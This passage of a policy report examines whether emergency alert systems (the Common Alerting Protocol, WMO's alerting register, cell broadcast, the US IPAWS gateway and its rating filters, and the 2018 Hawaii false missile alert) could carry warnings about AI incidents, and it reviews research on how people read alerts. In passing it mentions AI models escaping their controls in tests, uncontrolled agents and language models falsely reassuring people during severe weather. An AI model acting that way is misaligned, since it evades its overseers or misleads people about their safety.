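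Getting the mandate would be harder. Just over half of WMO's members report having legislation on early warning services, and only a third have comprehensive mandates that clearly define who is responsible for what across hazards. Governments that haven't settled this for floods and storms are unlikely to have settled who may warn the public about an AI system. The head of a weather service also lacks the authority to decide whether the AI agency, the cybersecurity agency or the police should issue these warnings. The government would have to decide that before anyone edits the Register.

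An AI company would face a higher barrier than an agency, because WMO's training page refers to nationally recognised authorities. A government could conceivably recognise a company for a narrow purpose, such as warning hospitals that use its model, but otherwise the company would have to send its warnings through an agency.

International bodies have a separate branch of the Register. If the EU AI Office or a network of AI safety institutes wanted its own entry, a Permanent Representative would have to submit an application stating the body's official status and how it planned to use the identifiers. WMO charges no fee and aims to decide within eight weeks. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the applicant can send more information or appeal. The main test is whether the identifiers will support alerting, and an AI body should be able to pass it.

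Few organisations seem to have taken this route. OID-base, a directory of such identifiers, lists only one entry under the branch, with no name beyond the number 0. An AI body might therefore find that staff have little practice with the written procedure. National entries look safer, at least to begin with.

WMO lets a registered authority issue its alerts publicly or privately, and according to OID-base, each Permanent Representative can assign identifiers for restricted alerts. An AI agency could therefore use the same identity for a public warning and for a private message to other governments.

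Receivers could infer from registration that a government had authorised the agency, but not that the agency was good at judging AI incidents, because Dubuisson and Christian's procedure does not test an applicant's expertise. Registration also would not oblige phone networks or websites to carry the agency's alerts. SWIC, a severe weather site, would probably not display them.

### The campaign to spread CAP

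Countries have adopted CAP more slowly than the UN hoped. In May 2021, WMO, ITU and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) called for every country to be capable of CAP-based alerting by 2025 (Norman, 2021, *WMO joins international organizations to issue call to action*). In June 2025, 37% of WMO's members still lacked that capacity.

The current campaign is Early Warnings for All, which the UN Secretary-General launched in 2022 to protect everyone on Earth with an early warning system by the end of 2027. It began with 30 countries, mostly poor or small island states, and has since opened to all. WMO leads the work on forecasting, ITU on getting warnings to people, UNDRR on risk knowledge and IFRC on preparedness. The campaign pays for much of the training and software behind the recent growth in CAP capacity. It covers weather, water, climate and related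 environmental events, so AI is outside its scope.

WMO has also written CAP into its rules. The World Meteorological Congress, its governing assembly, made CAP a recommended practice in 2023. At an extraordinary session in October 2025, the Congress added a section on early warning services to WMO's Technical Regulations. Saulo (2026), in *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress*, calls CAP and the Register "integral components" of the new rules.

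However, the new WMO regulations only recommend using CAP. In its letter of 3 August 2026, WMO distinguishes this recommendation from what members "shall" do, such as running warning services and designating official providers. WMO asks members to use CAP routinely "where feasible", to nominate editors for the Register and to update their entries. Gray and colleagues, writing just before the Congress voted, had described the use of CAP as a requirement in the new regulations.

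This suggests that AI agencies should not expect a format they recommend to be adopted quickly. WMO got about a third of its members to use CAP regularly, even with free software, funded trainers and a hazard that every country takes seriously. AI agencies would have an easier task in one respect, because they could start with the few countries that have large AI companies.

### Getting alerts to phones

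CAP can directly feed cell broadcast, the channel most people would associate with an emergency alert. *Scaling Up Cell Broadcast for Last-mile Early Warning Delivery* (Lian and Gray, 2025) describes how the alerting authority sends a CAP message to a gateway, usually under government control, which verifies the message and formats it for phones. A second system inside the mobile network then identifies which cell towers cover the danger zone. The phones sound a distinctive tone and can show the text in the language they are set to.

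The message travels on a separate channel from calls and data, so congestion does not delay it. The network keeps no record of who received it, which protects privacy but means the sender cannot tell how many people it reached. iPhones and recent Android phones support the system by default.

Far fewer countries have cell broadcast than CAP. In the ITU presentation *CAP Implementation*, Grangeat (2026) counts 36 countries with a working cell broadcast system by 2025 and 11 more in the final stage of building one. According to ITU's *Early Warnings for All Initiative*, Europe moved early because a 2018 EU law required member states to set up mobile alerts by 2022. Lian and Gray name funding and limited awareness as the main barriers elsewhere.

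ITU's count of countries with cell broadcast depends heavily on definitions. ITU's *Early Warnings for All* (2025), a flyer for the third quarter of the year, lists 45 countries as deploying it. The next quarter's version (ITU, 2025) lists 37. It is very unlikely that eight countries switched their systems off within three months. Lian and Gray's count of about 45 includes countries that were still deploying cell broadcast, while the 45 in ITU's *Early Warnings for All/Emergency Telecommunications Cheat Sheet* (2025) also includes countries that send text messages to phones in a given location. The lower figures, 36 or 37, are probably the best estimate of working cell broadcast systems at the end of 2025. Both flyers report that around 140 countries have no inclusive mobile warning system.

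### How far AI alerts could use these channels

The adoption figures show that many countries already have people, software and delivery channels that can handle a CAP message. An AI agency in one of these countries could use the existing route to broadcasters and phones instead of building its own. It would need permission, which in most places means an agreement with the weather office or the disaster agency.

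For AI incident alerts, the 34% figure for regular sharing is more useful than the 63% figure for capacity. AI alerts would hopefully be rare, so a channel that carried nothing else might fail when needed because staff had left, passwords had expired or a feed had moved. Regular weather alerts keep the equipment in use and the staff in practice. An agency would be much better off sending AI alerts through a channel already used every week than through software installed after a workshop and hardly used since.

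Timely alerts would also depend on whether someone is on duty to send them. About two thirds of WMO's members provide warnings around the clock all year, while a fifth do not, mostly because they lack money or qualified staff. An AI incident can begin at any hour and spread across time zones, so a weather office that closes overnight could delay an alert by longer than the incident lasts. Some services extend their hours when they expect dangerous weather, but they are unlikely to have advance notice of an AI incident.

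The adoption counts are much less informative about alerts between governments. The people who need to know about a stolen model or an uncontrolled AI agent work in security agencies, AI institutes and ministries, and WMO's figures do not show whether any of these organizations can receive CAP messages. The organizations could reuse the format and the free software, but would have to set up their own connections. A handful of agencies could do that much faster than 193 weather services if they agreed on who should receive which alerts.

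Weather services adopted CAP for hazards they already knew how to detect and describe, and many did so with outside money and training. Its popularity with them therefore does not show that it suits AI incidents.

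## What working warning systems show: filtering, false alarms and inconsistent ratings

In the United States, a CAP message can reach broadcasters and phones across a whole state within seconds. It travels through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a hub that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone companies, reports in its order *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) that more than 2,000 federal, state, tribal and local authorities use IPAWS.

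### From the agency to the phone

Suppose a chemical plant leaks and the county emergency office wants residents to stay indoors. An officer writes the warning in commercial alerting software, marks the area, chooses the channels to carry it and sends it to IPAWS with a digital signature. IPAWS holds all its senders' public keys so it can check their signatures, and it adds its own signature before passing the message on.

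Radio, television, cable and satellite companies receive the message through the Emergency Alert System (EAS). Their equipment collects it from IPAWS over the internet and airs it if the alert covers their audience's area. They also pick up an older kind of alert, a burst of audio codes relayed from station to station. If both versions arrive, they must air the CAP one, which can hold more detail. In June 2026 the FCC decided to keep the older chain as a backup. Broadcasters had argued that it still works when the internet or phone service fails. An AI incident that disrupted the internet would probably stop CAP messages before the older ones.

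Phones receive the message through Wireless Emergency Alerts. A federal gateway screens it and forwards it to the phone companies that have chosen to take part. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023), each company's gateway must confirm where the message came from, check it for errors and work out which transmitters cover the area. If a check fails, the gateway must report the error immediately. The company must also keep a log of its alerts for at least 12 months, so investigators can find out when each one arrived and whether it went out.

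The text on the phone can be at most 360 characters, or about 60 words. That is enough to tell people to stop using a product but leaves very little room to explain why.

### Eight combinations out of 125

The warning about the chemical leak would normally go to phones as an Imminent Threat Alert. The FCC's rule for this class, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, accepts only two of the five values for each CAP rating.

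| Rating | Values that pass | Values that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Immediate, Expected | Future, Past, Unknown |
| Severity | Extreme, Severe | Moderate, Minor, Unknown |
| Certainty | Observed, Likely | Possible, Unlikely, Unknown |

Three ratings with five values each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, of which 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 (6.4%) pass the filter. The share of alerts that pass may differ, since senders use some combinations far more often than others. The filter blocks all 61 combinations that include at least one Unknown, almost half the total.

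The filter also does not weigh one rating against another. An alert for a severe storm with a 60% chance passes, but an alert for a catastrophe with a 40% chance fails, because any probability of 50% or less counts as Possible. This may be a reasonable way to limit false alarms about weather, but it could block the most important AI warnings, because an official who has just learned of a dangerous model may put the chance of disaster at 10% or have no estimate.

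Urgency measures how soon people should act rather than how soon the danger will arrive, so it is less of an obstacle than it looks. If a stolen model might cause harm next month but hospitals need to disconnect a system today, the sender could reasonably choose Immediate.

The thresholds have been stable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) had the same ones, and so does an unofficial copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 11 February 2026. The FCC's June 2026 proposals would not change them.

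FEMA's training material presents the thresholds as requirements for any phone alert, but under the rule they apply only to Imminent Threat Alerts. Child abduction alerts have their own five criteria, such as police confirmation that someone has taken a child. A Public Safety Message, which advises people how to protect themselves, needs no minimum ratings but can only accompany another alert, so an agency couldn't use one as the first warning about an AI incident.

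The most useful exception for AI is the National Alert, which the President, someone the President designates or the head of FEMA can issue for the whole country or for a region. It has no minimum ratings, phone companies must process it before any other alert, and users cannot opt out of it. An alert about an uncertain but potentially enormous AI threat could therefore reach every participating network, but only if one of these few people decided to send it.

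The federal gateway also filters on fields other than the ratings. An early draft of the American CAP profile, the *CAP v1.1 IPAWS Public Review Profile*, describes a gateway that rejects any message with a restriction, a list of addresses or a scope other than Public. This is good protection against accidentally sending a confidential AI alert to millions of phones. The draft also requires at least one area with an official location code and limits phone alerts to 24 hours. A general warning about a chatbot would need an area that covers all its users, and an alert about a stolen model would have to be reissued every day until the danger passed.

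The ratings can also control sirens, according to WMO's training page *Anatomy of a CAP Alert Message*. The choice of one word can therefore determine whether a town hears a siren or an official only receives an email.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The alert was false and went out while the state's emergency management agency was holding a drill.

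*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), an FCC official's testimony to a Senate committee, describes how the drill went wrong. It took place during a change of shift. The night supervisor mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand and left no written notice. The day supervisor assumed that the night shift would run the drill and was not in the watch centre when it began. The staff on duty then heard a recording that included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". One employee believed the attack was real and sent a live alert, which nobody else had to approve.

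The alert went out at 8:07. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, quoted in HSToday, said the state agency cancelled it at 8:12, which stopped further transmission, and then asked FEMA for guidance. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* puts the agency's first announcement on social media at 8:20. The official correction reached phones and broadcasters 38 minutes after the alert, at about 8:45.

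The agency withdrew the message in five minutes but took another 33 to tell people through the same channels that there was no danger. McGinnis explains that the checklist for the drill had no step for correcting a false alert. The staff had written the missile warning in advance but had not prepared a correction.

In Hawaii, procedure failed much more clearly than the format did. CAP has a separate status for exercises, but the employee meant to send a real alert, so he would not have selected it. CAP 1.2 also has an all-clear code, which the agency could have used within minutes. The closest thing to a fault in the format is that a Cancel message is not guaranteed to reach people who have already read the alert. In Hawaii, it only stopped the alert from spreading further.

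The delivery system worked as its designers intended. McGinnis reports that most broadcasters received and relayed the alert within seconds, as did all four nationwide phone companies operating in Hawaii. None of them had the discretion to question it. A ratings threshold could not have stopped the message either, because it relies on the sender's own assessment of the event, and an employee who expects a missile will choose high ratings.

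The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, called the misunderstanding about the exercise the "primary human error". But it also faulted the agency for letting one person send such an alert alone. The second point seems to me the more important lesson for other agencies, since people will always mishear things.

Hawaii's agency soon introduced a two-person rule for tests and actual missile alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). McGinnis also recommends using separate software for live and test messages, and sending corrections over every system that carried the false alert.

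An AI agency could easily repeat Hawaii's mistake. AI companies set up tests in which a model appears to escape its controls or help with an attack, and a log from one might look alarming to someone who didn't know it came from a test. The agency should require a second person to approve each alert. This would take a minute or two, a delay that matters for an incoming missile but rarely would for an AI incident. The agency should also write its correction message before it sends its first alert.

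### Forged and hijacked alerts

Attackers have put false warnings on American airwaves for more than a decade. In 2013, intruders broadcast a warning of a zombie attack through alerting equipment that still had its default passwords, as the FCC chairman recalled in June 2026. Other attackers sent cable subscribers in Jefferson County a false alert about a "radiological hazard". Radio Ink's *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* reports that hackers who broke into radio stations in Texas and Virginia in late 2025 aired fake alert tones and obscene language. Successful attacks continued into 2026.

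The FCC had asked stations to secure their equipment in 2020, 2022 and 2025. Some did not, so on 25 June 2026 the commissioners voted 3–0 to make basic precautions compulsory. *FCC Adopts New Cybersecurity Requirements for Alerting Systems* (Winslow, 2026) lists strong passwords, prompt security updates and a firewall or equivalent. The FCC puts the cost at no more than $26 million a year, or roughly $1,000 for each of about 25,800 broadcasters and other providers. It dropped a broader proposal that would have required them to write cybersecurity risk plans and report break-ins, partly because of the burden on small stations.

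The intruders in these cases entered at the stations and cable systems, downstream of IPAWS, and none seems to have sent a forged CAP message through it. Even perfect signatures on CAP messages would not have kept them out, because they could broadcast their own audio without sending a CAP message.

American stations must already reject a CAP message with an invalid signature, but they may air one with no signature. The FCC proposes to make them reject unsigned messages too, which would be considerably stricter than CAP's own rule. The main risk is that stations would reject genuine alerts by mistake. In the national test of 2023, 23 of 20,682 participants, or about one in 900, reported a problem with the signature. This is encouraging, although a test that everyone has prepared for may go more smoothly than a sudden emergency.

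The older audio alerts are much harder to secure. Adding a signature could delay each alert by 8.6 seconds, possibly again at every station in the chain. The FCC is asking for comments on whether this would be worthwhile. For now, the audio alerts remain easier to forge than the newer ones, even though they would be the most useful backup during an internet failure.

A forged AI alert might be more convincing than a forged weather warning, because people can look out of the window for a tornado but have no simple way to check whether a model has escaped. An agency that issued public AI alerts would need to publish them in a second place at the same time, such as its website, so that journalists and companies could confirm them.

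### Ratings and languages in real alerts

Large collections of past alerts could show how senders use CAP's fields. The IFRC's Alert Hub receives about 55,000 alerts a day. UNDRR reports that researchers are using this collection to study coverage of disaster-prone areas, range of languages, clarity of recommended actions and opportunities for public feedback. The researchers share their results with the agencies that issue the alerts, but two searches in December 2026 found none published.

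Even a study of all these alerts could mislead if it gave each alert equal weight, because an overall figure for missing instructions or translations would mostly reflect the habits of the busiest senders. Togo's weather service, for example, issued 47 alerts between February 2024 and July 2025, fewer than the Hub collects in two minutes on average. Researchers would learn more by calculating the figure for each country separately.

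UNDRR's list of research questions also leaves out whether countries rate the same hazard alike. Some indirect evidence suggests that they don't. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), a paper on how weather services set warning levels, finds that warning systems around the world vary considerably in their design and in the information they convey. The paper does not measure CAP ratings, but services that define their levels differently will probably fill in CAP's fields differently.

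A risk matrix is a grid that gives forecasters a warning level for each combination of an event's severity and probability. *Warnings based on risk matrices* proposes using the same grid to set CAP's severity and certainty. Setting urgency also requires knowing how much time is left before the hazard begins.

This works only if the grid's divisions match CAP's definitions. CAP divides Possible from Likely at 50%, so if a service grouped all probabilities between 40% and 60% together, the forecaster would have to choose between the two for events in that group. In the United States, that choice could decide whether phones sound an alarm.

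A risk matrix also depends on good probability estimates. With so few past cases, one for AI would produce ratings that look precise but are based largely on guesswork. It could still make ratings more consistent if the agencies agreed on example incidents and how to rate them, but consistent ratings can still all be too high or all be too low.

The American thresholds could also make ratings less reliable, because they give senders a reason to exaggerate. Of the 117 combinations that the filter blocks, 36 fail on only one rating. An official convinced that the public needs to know could get any of these through by changing one word, such as Possible to Likely. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to compare the original ratings with later evidence about each event. Senders of AI alerts would be strongly tempted to exaggerate, since the honest certainty rating would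 often be the one that blocked the alert.

Whether a phone alert is available in several languages depends partly on how common the hazard is. The FCC decided to create multilingual templates for the alerts that agencies issue often, which cover tornadoes, flash floods, severe thunderstorms, snow squalls, dust storms, hurricanes, storm surges, extreme wind and tests (Federal Register, 2025). An AI agency would have to arrange its own translations, and it would be sensible to do so before an emergency.

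### Alert fatigue

Washington State's emergency managers told the FCC that alerts must be accurate, consistent and free of duplicates, so that people do not tire of them or lose trust. Their view is based on experience rather than measurement, but the FCC also considers duplicates a problem and has proposed a universal identification number that would help equipment block them.

The event code also limits which alerts can go to phones. In FEMA's (2025) list of event codes, an Avalanche Warning can go to phones but an Avalanche Watch cannot. The warning is for conditions that are imminent or under way, while the watch means that avalanches are likely in the next day or two. AI agencies could similarly send watches to companies and officials, and warnings to the public.

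Phone users can also switch off alerts, but only by class, not by hazard. Someone tired of flood warnings may turn off all Imminent Threat Alerts, including any future ones about AI. Years of weather alerts, good and bad, would therefore affect how many people an AI agency could reach through this channel. If the agency sent too many alerts itself, some people might switch them off and stop receiving tornado warnings too.

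### The national test of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, FEMA and the FCC ran the first nationwide test of the Emergency Alert System since 2023, and all American radio stations had to take part (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide Emergency Alert System Test Set for November*). Initial reports that day pointed to no major technical problems (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*). FEMA (2026) called the test successful but has yet to review the results with the FCC. The stations' detailed data are due on 4 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted*), so nobody yet knows how many stations failed to receive or relay the message.

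The test did not include phones, so it provides no new evidence about the gateway or its thresholds, but it does offer a small lesson about public trust. It followed a series of failures at large companies, including outages at JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines the day before. *Stay calm — the government is just testing the emergency alert system today* (Bressner, 2026) reported that viral posts claimed the test would begin a 90-day national blackout, even though FEMA had announced the date in September. FEMA had to reply that there were "no blackouts, no secret emergencies". A real AI alert might well arrive during a similar run of failures, when many people would already have their own explanation for them.

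### Hazards that senders have never alerted before

Operational records are good evidence of failures that have occurred, such as the one in Hawaii, but even the records of weather warnings include few of the most extreme events.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) examines whether AI models wrongly tell people they are safe during dangerous weather. Its final collection has 69 cases based on real American alerts, none rated Extreme, so the study could not test how the models handle the worst events. An earlier version had ten tsunami cases, all of them test warnings. CAP's status field is supposed to separate tests from emergencies, but under the early American profile, senders were told to mark a test as Actual if the public was meant to receive it. Software then has to recognise the test from its event code or wording.

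AI alerts would be even rarer than tsunami warnings, and no archive can show how well officials would rate one or whether the public would follow it. The Hawaii alert is probably the closest thing to a test. It warned of a missile attack, which the state had never experienced, and it went out as a Civil Danger Warning, according to PreventionWeb's *All-hazards preparedness improvement action plan and report*. An AI alert might need a similarly general code. Phone companies and broadcasters delivered the unfamiliar warning as quickly as a familiar one, so delivery would probably work for AI too. Watch centre staff had much more trouble deciding whether the danger was real, even though they had a clearer idea of what a missile attack was than officials would probably have of an AI incident.

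## Do structured warnings work: evidence from experiments on readers

OASIS describes CAP as a template for effective warnings, based on academic research and practical experience. Experiments support including most of the information the template has fields for, but CAP makes the most useful fields optional, and senders often omit them.

Warning researchers recommend five kinds of content: who is sending the message, what the hazard is, where it is, when to act and what to do. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,080 American phone alerts from 2012 to 2022 and found all five in only 8.5% of them. Senders left out the source and the time most often. CAP messages always record the sender and the time of sending, but people who get an alert on their phone see only the text.

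### Which contents matter most

The most detailed experiments come from START, a Maryland research consortium that studies terrorism and how people respond to it. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports seven online experiments with 2,012 people and one laboratory experiment with 155, all run in 2013. Participants imagined getting an alert on their phone, usually about radiation. They then rated how well they understood it, whether they believed it, how much danger they felt they were in and whether they would look for more information before acting. Researchers call this search for more information "milling", and it delays people's response.

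These ratings don't measure behaviour. *Effects of COVID-19 Emergency Alert Text Messages on Practicing Preventive Behaviors*, a South Korean survey, notes that most earlier studies of alert texts measured what people intended to do in imaginary emergencies, which may not predict what they do in real ones.

In one of the START experiments, 468 people read either a complete alert of 1,380 characters or a version missing one of its five kinds of content. With the complete alert, 52% of readers scored in the upper half for understanding how to protect themselves. Without the instructions, 17% did (standardised effect β = −0.48). Leaving out the instructions also increased milling (β = 0.16). Without a description of the hazard, people understood the risk less well (β of about −0.27) and felt less personally at risk (β = −0.14). Removing the source, place or time had no clear effect on understanding.

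CAP requires the sender's identity but not a description or an instruction, which is roughly the reverse of what these readers needed. Receiving software needs the sender's identity, but an AI profile could reasonably also require a description and an instruction in public alerts.

The order of the contents mattered much less. For 90-character alerts, putting the source and instructions first worked slightly better than the standard order, which began with the hazard and ended with the source. The clearest gain was in readers' sense of being at risk, but it could easily have been chance (β = 0.12, p = 0.08). In focus groups, the source-first order confused people who read the 1,380-character version, because they had to read a long list of instructions before learning what had happened.

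Wording seems to matter too, even when an alert's contents are complete. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, tested alerts about blackouts, police incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow and chemical releases. Some followed agencies' usual style, in complete and incomplete versions, and others used the Warning Lexicon, a collection of standard phrases for 48 hazards. The Lexicon alerts scored highest on understanding, belief and people's confidence that they could protect themselves, ahead of even the complete alerts in the usual style.

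*Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) reports an experiment that compared three types of alert with 973 participants from New York City. The results favoured the Lexicon, but the three types did not differ on five of the outcomes, including feeling personally at risk, being able to decide what to do and wanting more information. A repeat with 1,676 people in five other cities also favoured the Lexicon. Sutton reports which alerts did better but not by how much, so the practical benefit is hard to judge.

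Which contents matter most may also depend on the hazard. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed each of the five contents in turn from alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release, and the effects differed between the two.

### Longer messages

START's laboratory experiment compared alerts of different lengths. The percentages below are the shares of readers who scored in the upper half on each measure.

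| Measure | 90 characters, standard order | 90 characters, new order | 140 characters | 1,380 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and belief | 33% | 44% | 43% | 80% |
| Feeling personally at risk | 38% | 59% | 37% | 66% |
| Milling | 54% | 52% | 54% | 29% |

The longest alert did much better than the standard one on all three measures (β = 0.42, 0.25 and −0.35). With only about 39 people per version, the smaller differences may be due to chance. Bean and colleagues suggest that people need enough detail to know exactly what to do, not 1,380 characters specifically, and that the length required varies by hazard.

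American phone alerts can now be up to 360 characters long, a length the experiment didn't test. CAP's description and instruction fields can hold much more, so an AI agency could use one message to send a short text to phones and a full explanation to websites and broadcasters.

Adding images to alerts has had mixed results. In another START experiment, a map marking the reader's own location increased the share who felt strongly at risk from 48% to 64%, but a map without the reader's location did not help. *Assessing Risk Following a Wireless Emergency Alert* examined whether short storm alerts are less effective without warning maps and radar images. People who imagined driving through an unfamiliar region judged the risk and severity much the same, and just as quickly, with all four types of alert.

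### What readers take "likely" to mean

In CAP, Likely means a probability above about 50%, but other organisations use the word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists ranges of 66–100% for the UN's climate panel (IPCC), 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO. An official trained on NATO's scale could therefore read a CAP alert rated Likely as more certain than its sender intended.

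According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews found that each person uses probability words fairly consistently, but that people differ widely in what they mean by them. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%.

Giving readers an official table of what probability terms mean does little to make them interpret the terms as intended. Budescu and colleagues studied how people interpret the IPCC's terms. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the numbers people gave agreed poorly with the IPCC's table, and that showing them the table helped only slightly. People also underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Readers might therefore think a "very unlikely" AI catastrophe is more probable than the sender meant.

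Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) observe in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore separate guidelines on what probability words mean. Writing the numerical range beside the word, as in their example "very unlikely (05–20%)", at least saves readers from looking it up. A sender could do this in CAP's description field, though software that filters alerts by their ratings would not use the range.

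Professionals may not agree on what warning words mean any better than the public does. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, surveyed 19 of the 24 forecasters at Scotland's avalanche service. They asked how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if a forecast called an avalanche "likely". Answers averaged 48 but ranged from 8 to 64. For "possible", they averaged 23 and ranged from 2 to 50. The 112 members of the public who answered the same questions gave similar averages, 50 and 28.

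Ten of the 19 forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less, a range that CAP defines as "Possible". Ebert and colleagues suggest that when an outcome is rare and severe, even a 10% chance may seem too high to call "possible". Officials rating AI incidents would probably also be inclined to choose a stronger word. Training them on CAP's definitions might help, but the IPCC's table had only a small benefit, so officials should probably also state their estimate as a number.

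### Severity levels and impacts

The same survey tested how people read a five-level avalanche danger scale. The scale's designers intend each level to mean a sharp rise in danger, and studies of real avalanches suggest that the risk multiplies by between 2 and 10 at each step. But the 320 members of the public who answered this part of the survey thought the danger rose by roughly equal amounts. On average, they put the chance of triggering an avalanche at 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84% for the five levels. Only about one in ten gave estimates that rose more steeply with each level, compared with about one in five forecasters.

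Both groups also greatly overestimated the danger. At the third level, half the public and half the forecasters estimated it at 50% or more, while one risk analysis puts the true figure at no more than about 1%. The survey did not accept fractions of a percent, but this can explain only a little of the gap, since most answers were far above the bottom of the scale.

CAP's severity ratings have not been tested in the same way, but they could easily mislead in a similar way. Readers may take Extreme to be one step worse than Severe, even though one AI incident could do thousands of times as much damage as another. Senders should therefore describe the expected harm in words or numbers as well as choose a rating.

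The evidence is less clear on how much describing the harm adds once people know what the hazard is. Olson, Walpole and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, showed 579 people in Sacramento alerts about a wildfire, a dam failure or a civil disturbance. Naming the hazard and its signs improved understanding and people's opinion of the sender for all three hazards, but it increased their confidence in deciding and acting only for the wildfire. The experiment changed the name and the signs together, and *Content Mapping* removed the hazard's name and its impact together, so neither can show whether impact-based warnings, which describe the likely damage instead of, say, the wind speed, lead to better decisions.

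For AI, a specific description such as "hospital software is giving wrong drug doses" would tell people far more than "AI incident".

In focus groups cited by *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings*, people also differed in how likely, severe and urgent a danger had to be before they wanted a warning. Because CAP rates likelihood, severity and urgency separately, delivery services could let users set their own threshold for each.

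### Telling people that the danger has passed

Agencies rarely send a message after the danger has ended, and those they do send often say only that the alert has expired or been cancelled. Walpole, Sutton and Olson (2025), in *Are we safe yet*, tested better follow-up messages on 815 people in Portland, Oregon. According to Sutton's summary, people who received a complete follow-up felt less need to look for information and more able to decide what to do. Sending a follow-up also improved the organisation's credibility and reputation.

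A complete follow-up tells people that the hazard is no longer a threat and what they may now do. CAP's Cancel type and its all-clear code do not supply this text, so an AI agency would have to write it. "You can use the app again" would be much more useful than "alert cancelled".

### When the hazard is unfamiliar

START also compared better-known and lesser-known hazards. Bean and colleagues expected people to know less about radiation than about tsunamis or active shooters. The table gives the share of readers who scored in the upper half for understanding, belief and ability to decide. Each row covers about 250 people.

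| Length | Radiation | Active shooter | Tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 characters | 28% | 33% | 51% |
| 140 characters | 34% | 54% | 51% |
| 1,380 characters | 62% | 59% | 74% |

People understood the radiation warning much less well than the tsunami warning when the alerts were short. The difference was no longer statistically significant with the longest alerts, and Bean and colleagues conclude that detailed messages can overcome people's preconceptions. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, since a gap of 12 percentage points remained, but an unfamiliar hazard evidently needs more explanation than a familiar one.

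Instructions can also help people who have little experience with a hazard. Fischer, Huntsman and colleagues (2023), in *You Have to Send the Right Message*, showed 1,050 people in Atlanta, Buffalo and Phoenix a social media warning about a tornado, a snow squall or a dust storm. Adding instructions to both the text and the picture improved understanding, belief and confidence in acting, regardless of how much experience people had with warnings about that hazard.

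But the benefits of clear instructions depend on having something useful to tell people, which is the main limit on applying the experiments to AI. *Message Design Matters* (Orton, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) used the same three hazards to study whether warnings teach people the correct actions. FEMA publishes research-based advice for fifteen hazards, but dust storms are not among them, so the study used the weather service's safety tips instead. For many AI incidents, there would be no existing tips to use.

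If there is nothing for the public to do yet, the alert should probably say so and give the time of the next update. One participant in a START focus group preferred "Update at 9:00 pm" to saying that a radiation warning "expires" at 9 pm, which seemed to imply that the radiation would be gone by then. An alert with no instruction at all would probably leave people confused and searching for information, as in the START experiment.

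The sender's name may be another problem. In one focus group, a mother said the abbreviation "US DHS", for the Department of Homeland Security, looked like something on a package of meat. Some participants trusted a radiation alert from the Denver police because they knew the police, while others asked what the police could know about radiation. An alert signed "UK AISI", for the AI Security Institute, would probably puzzle even more people, so the institute should spell out its name and say that it is part of the government.

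### Officials as readers

If an AI alert goes to governments first, its readers will be officials who can ask questions and may already have a plan. In the one focus group START held with emergency managers, participants agreed that only the 1,380-character alert contained enough information to keep people safe. They still preferred 140 characters for the public because they believed people would not read more. Professional opinion is therefore a doubtful guide to alert length.

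One manager said they would act at once on an alert about a flash flood or a shooter but would try to verify one about radiation, because it was harder to understand. Another said that after reading a radiation alert, they would look for more information before taking shelter. These are only two people's remarks, but an official receiving the first alert about a stolen AI model would have even more reason to check it. The sender should include a phone number that someone will answer and a case number to quote, so that the official can check quickly.

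Some evidence from a real emergency suggests that a link to more information need not slow people down. Bean and colleagues surveyed 496 people who had received phone alerts during the 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado. Those who got a message with a link began avoiding flooded areas an average of 112 minutes after the first phone alert, compared with 298 minutes for those who did not. The researchers did not decide who got a link, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and respondents recalled these times months later. The researchers also found no relationship between how frightened people felt and how soon they began avoiding flooded areas (r = −0.03), so there is little reason to make AI alerts sound scarier than the facts warrant.

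## What AI incident rules and proposals require an alert to say

The main AI laws require reports rather than alerts. Developers have between one and fifteen days to report an incident to the authorities, and for most kinds of incident the duty begins only after someone has suffered harm.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Longest delay allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
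| The same law, if death or serious injury is imminent | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | State government | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

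### California and New York

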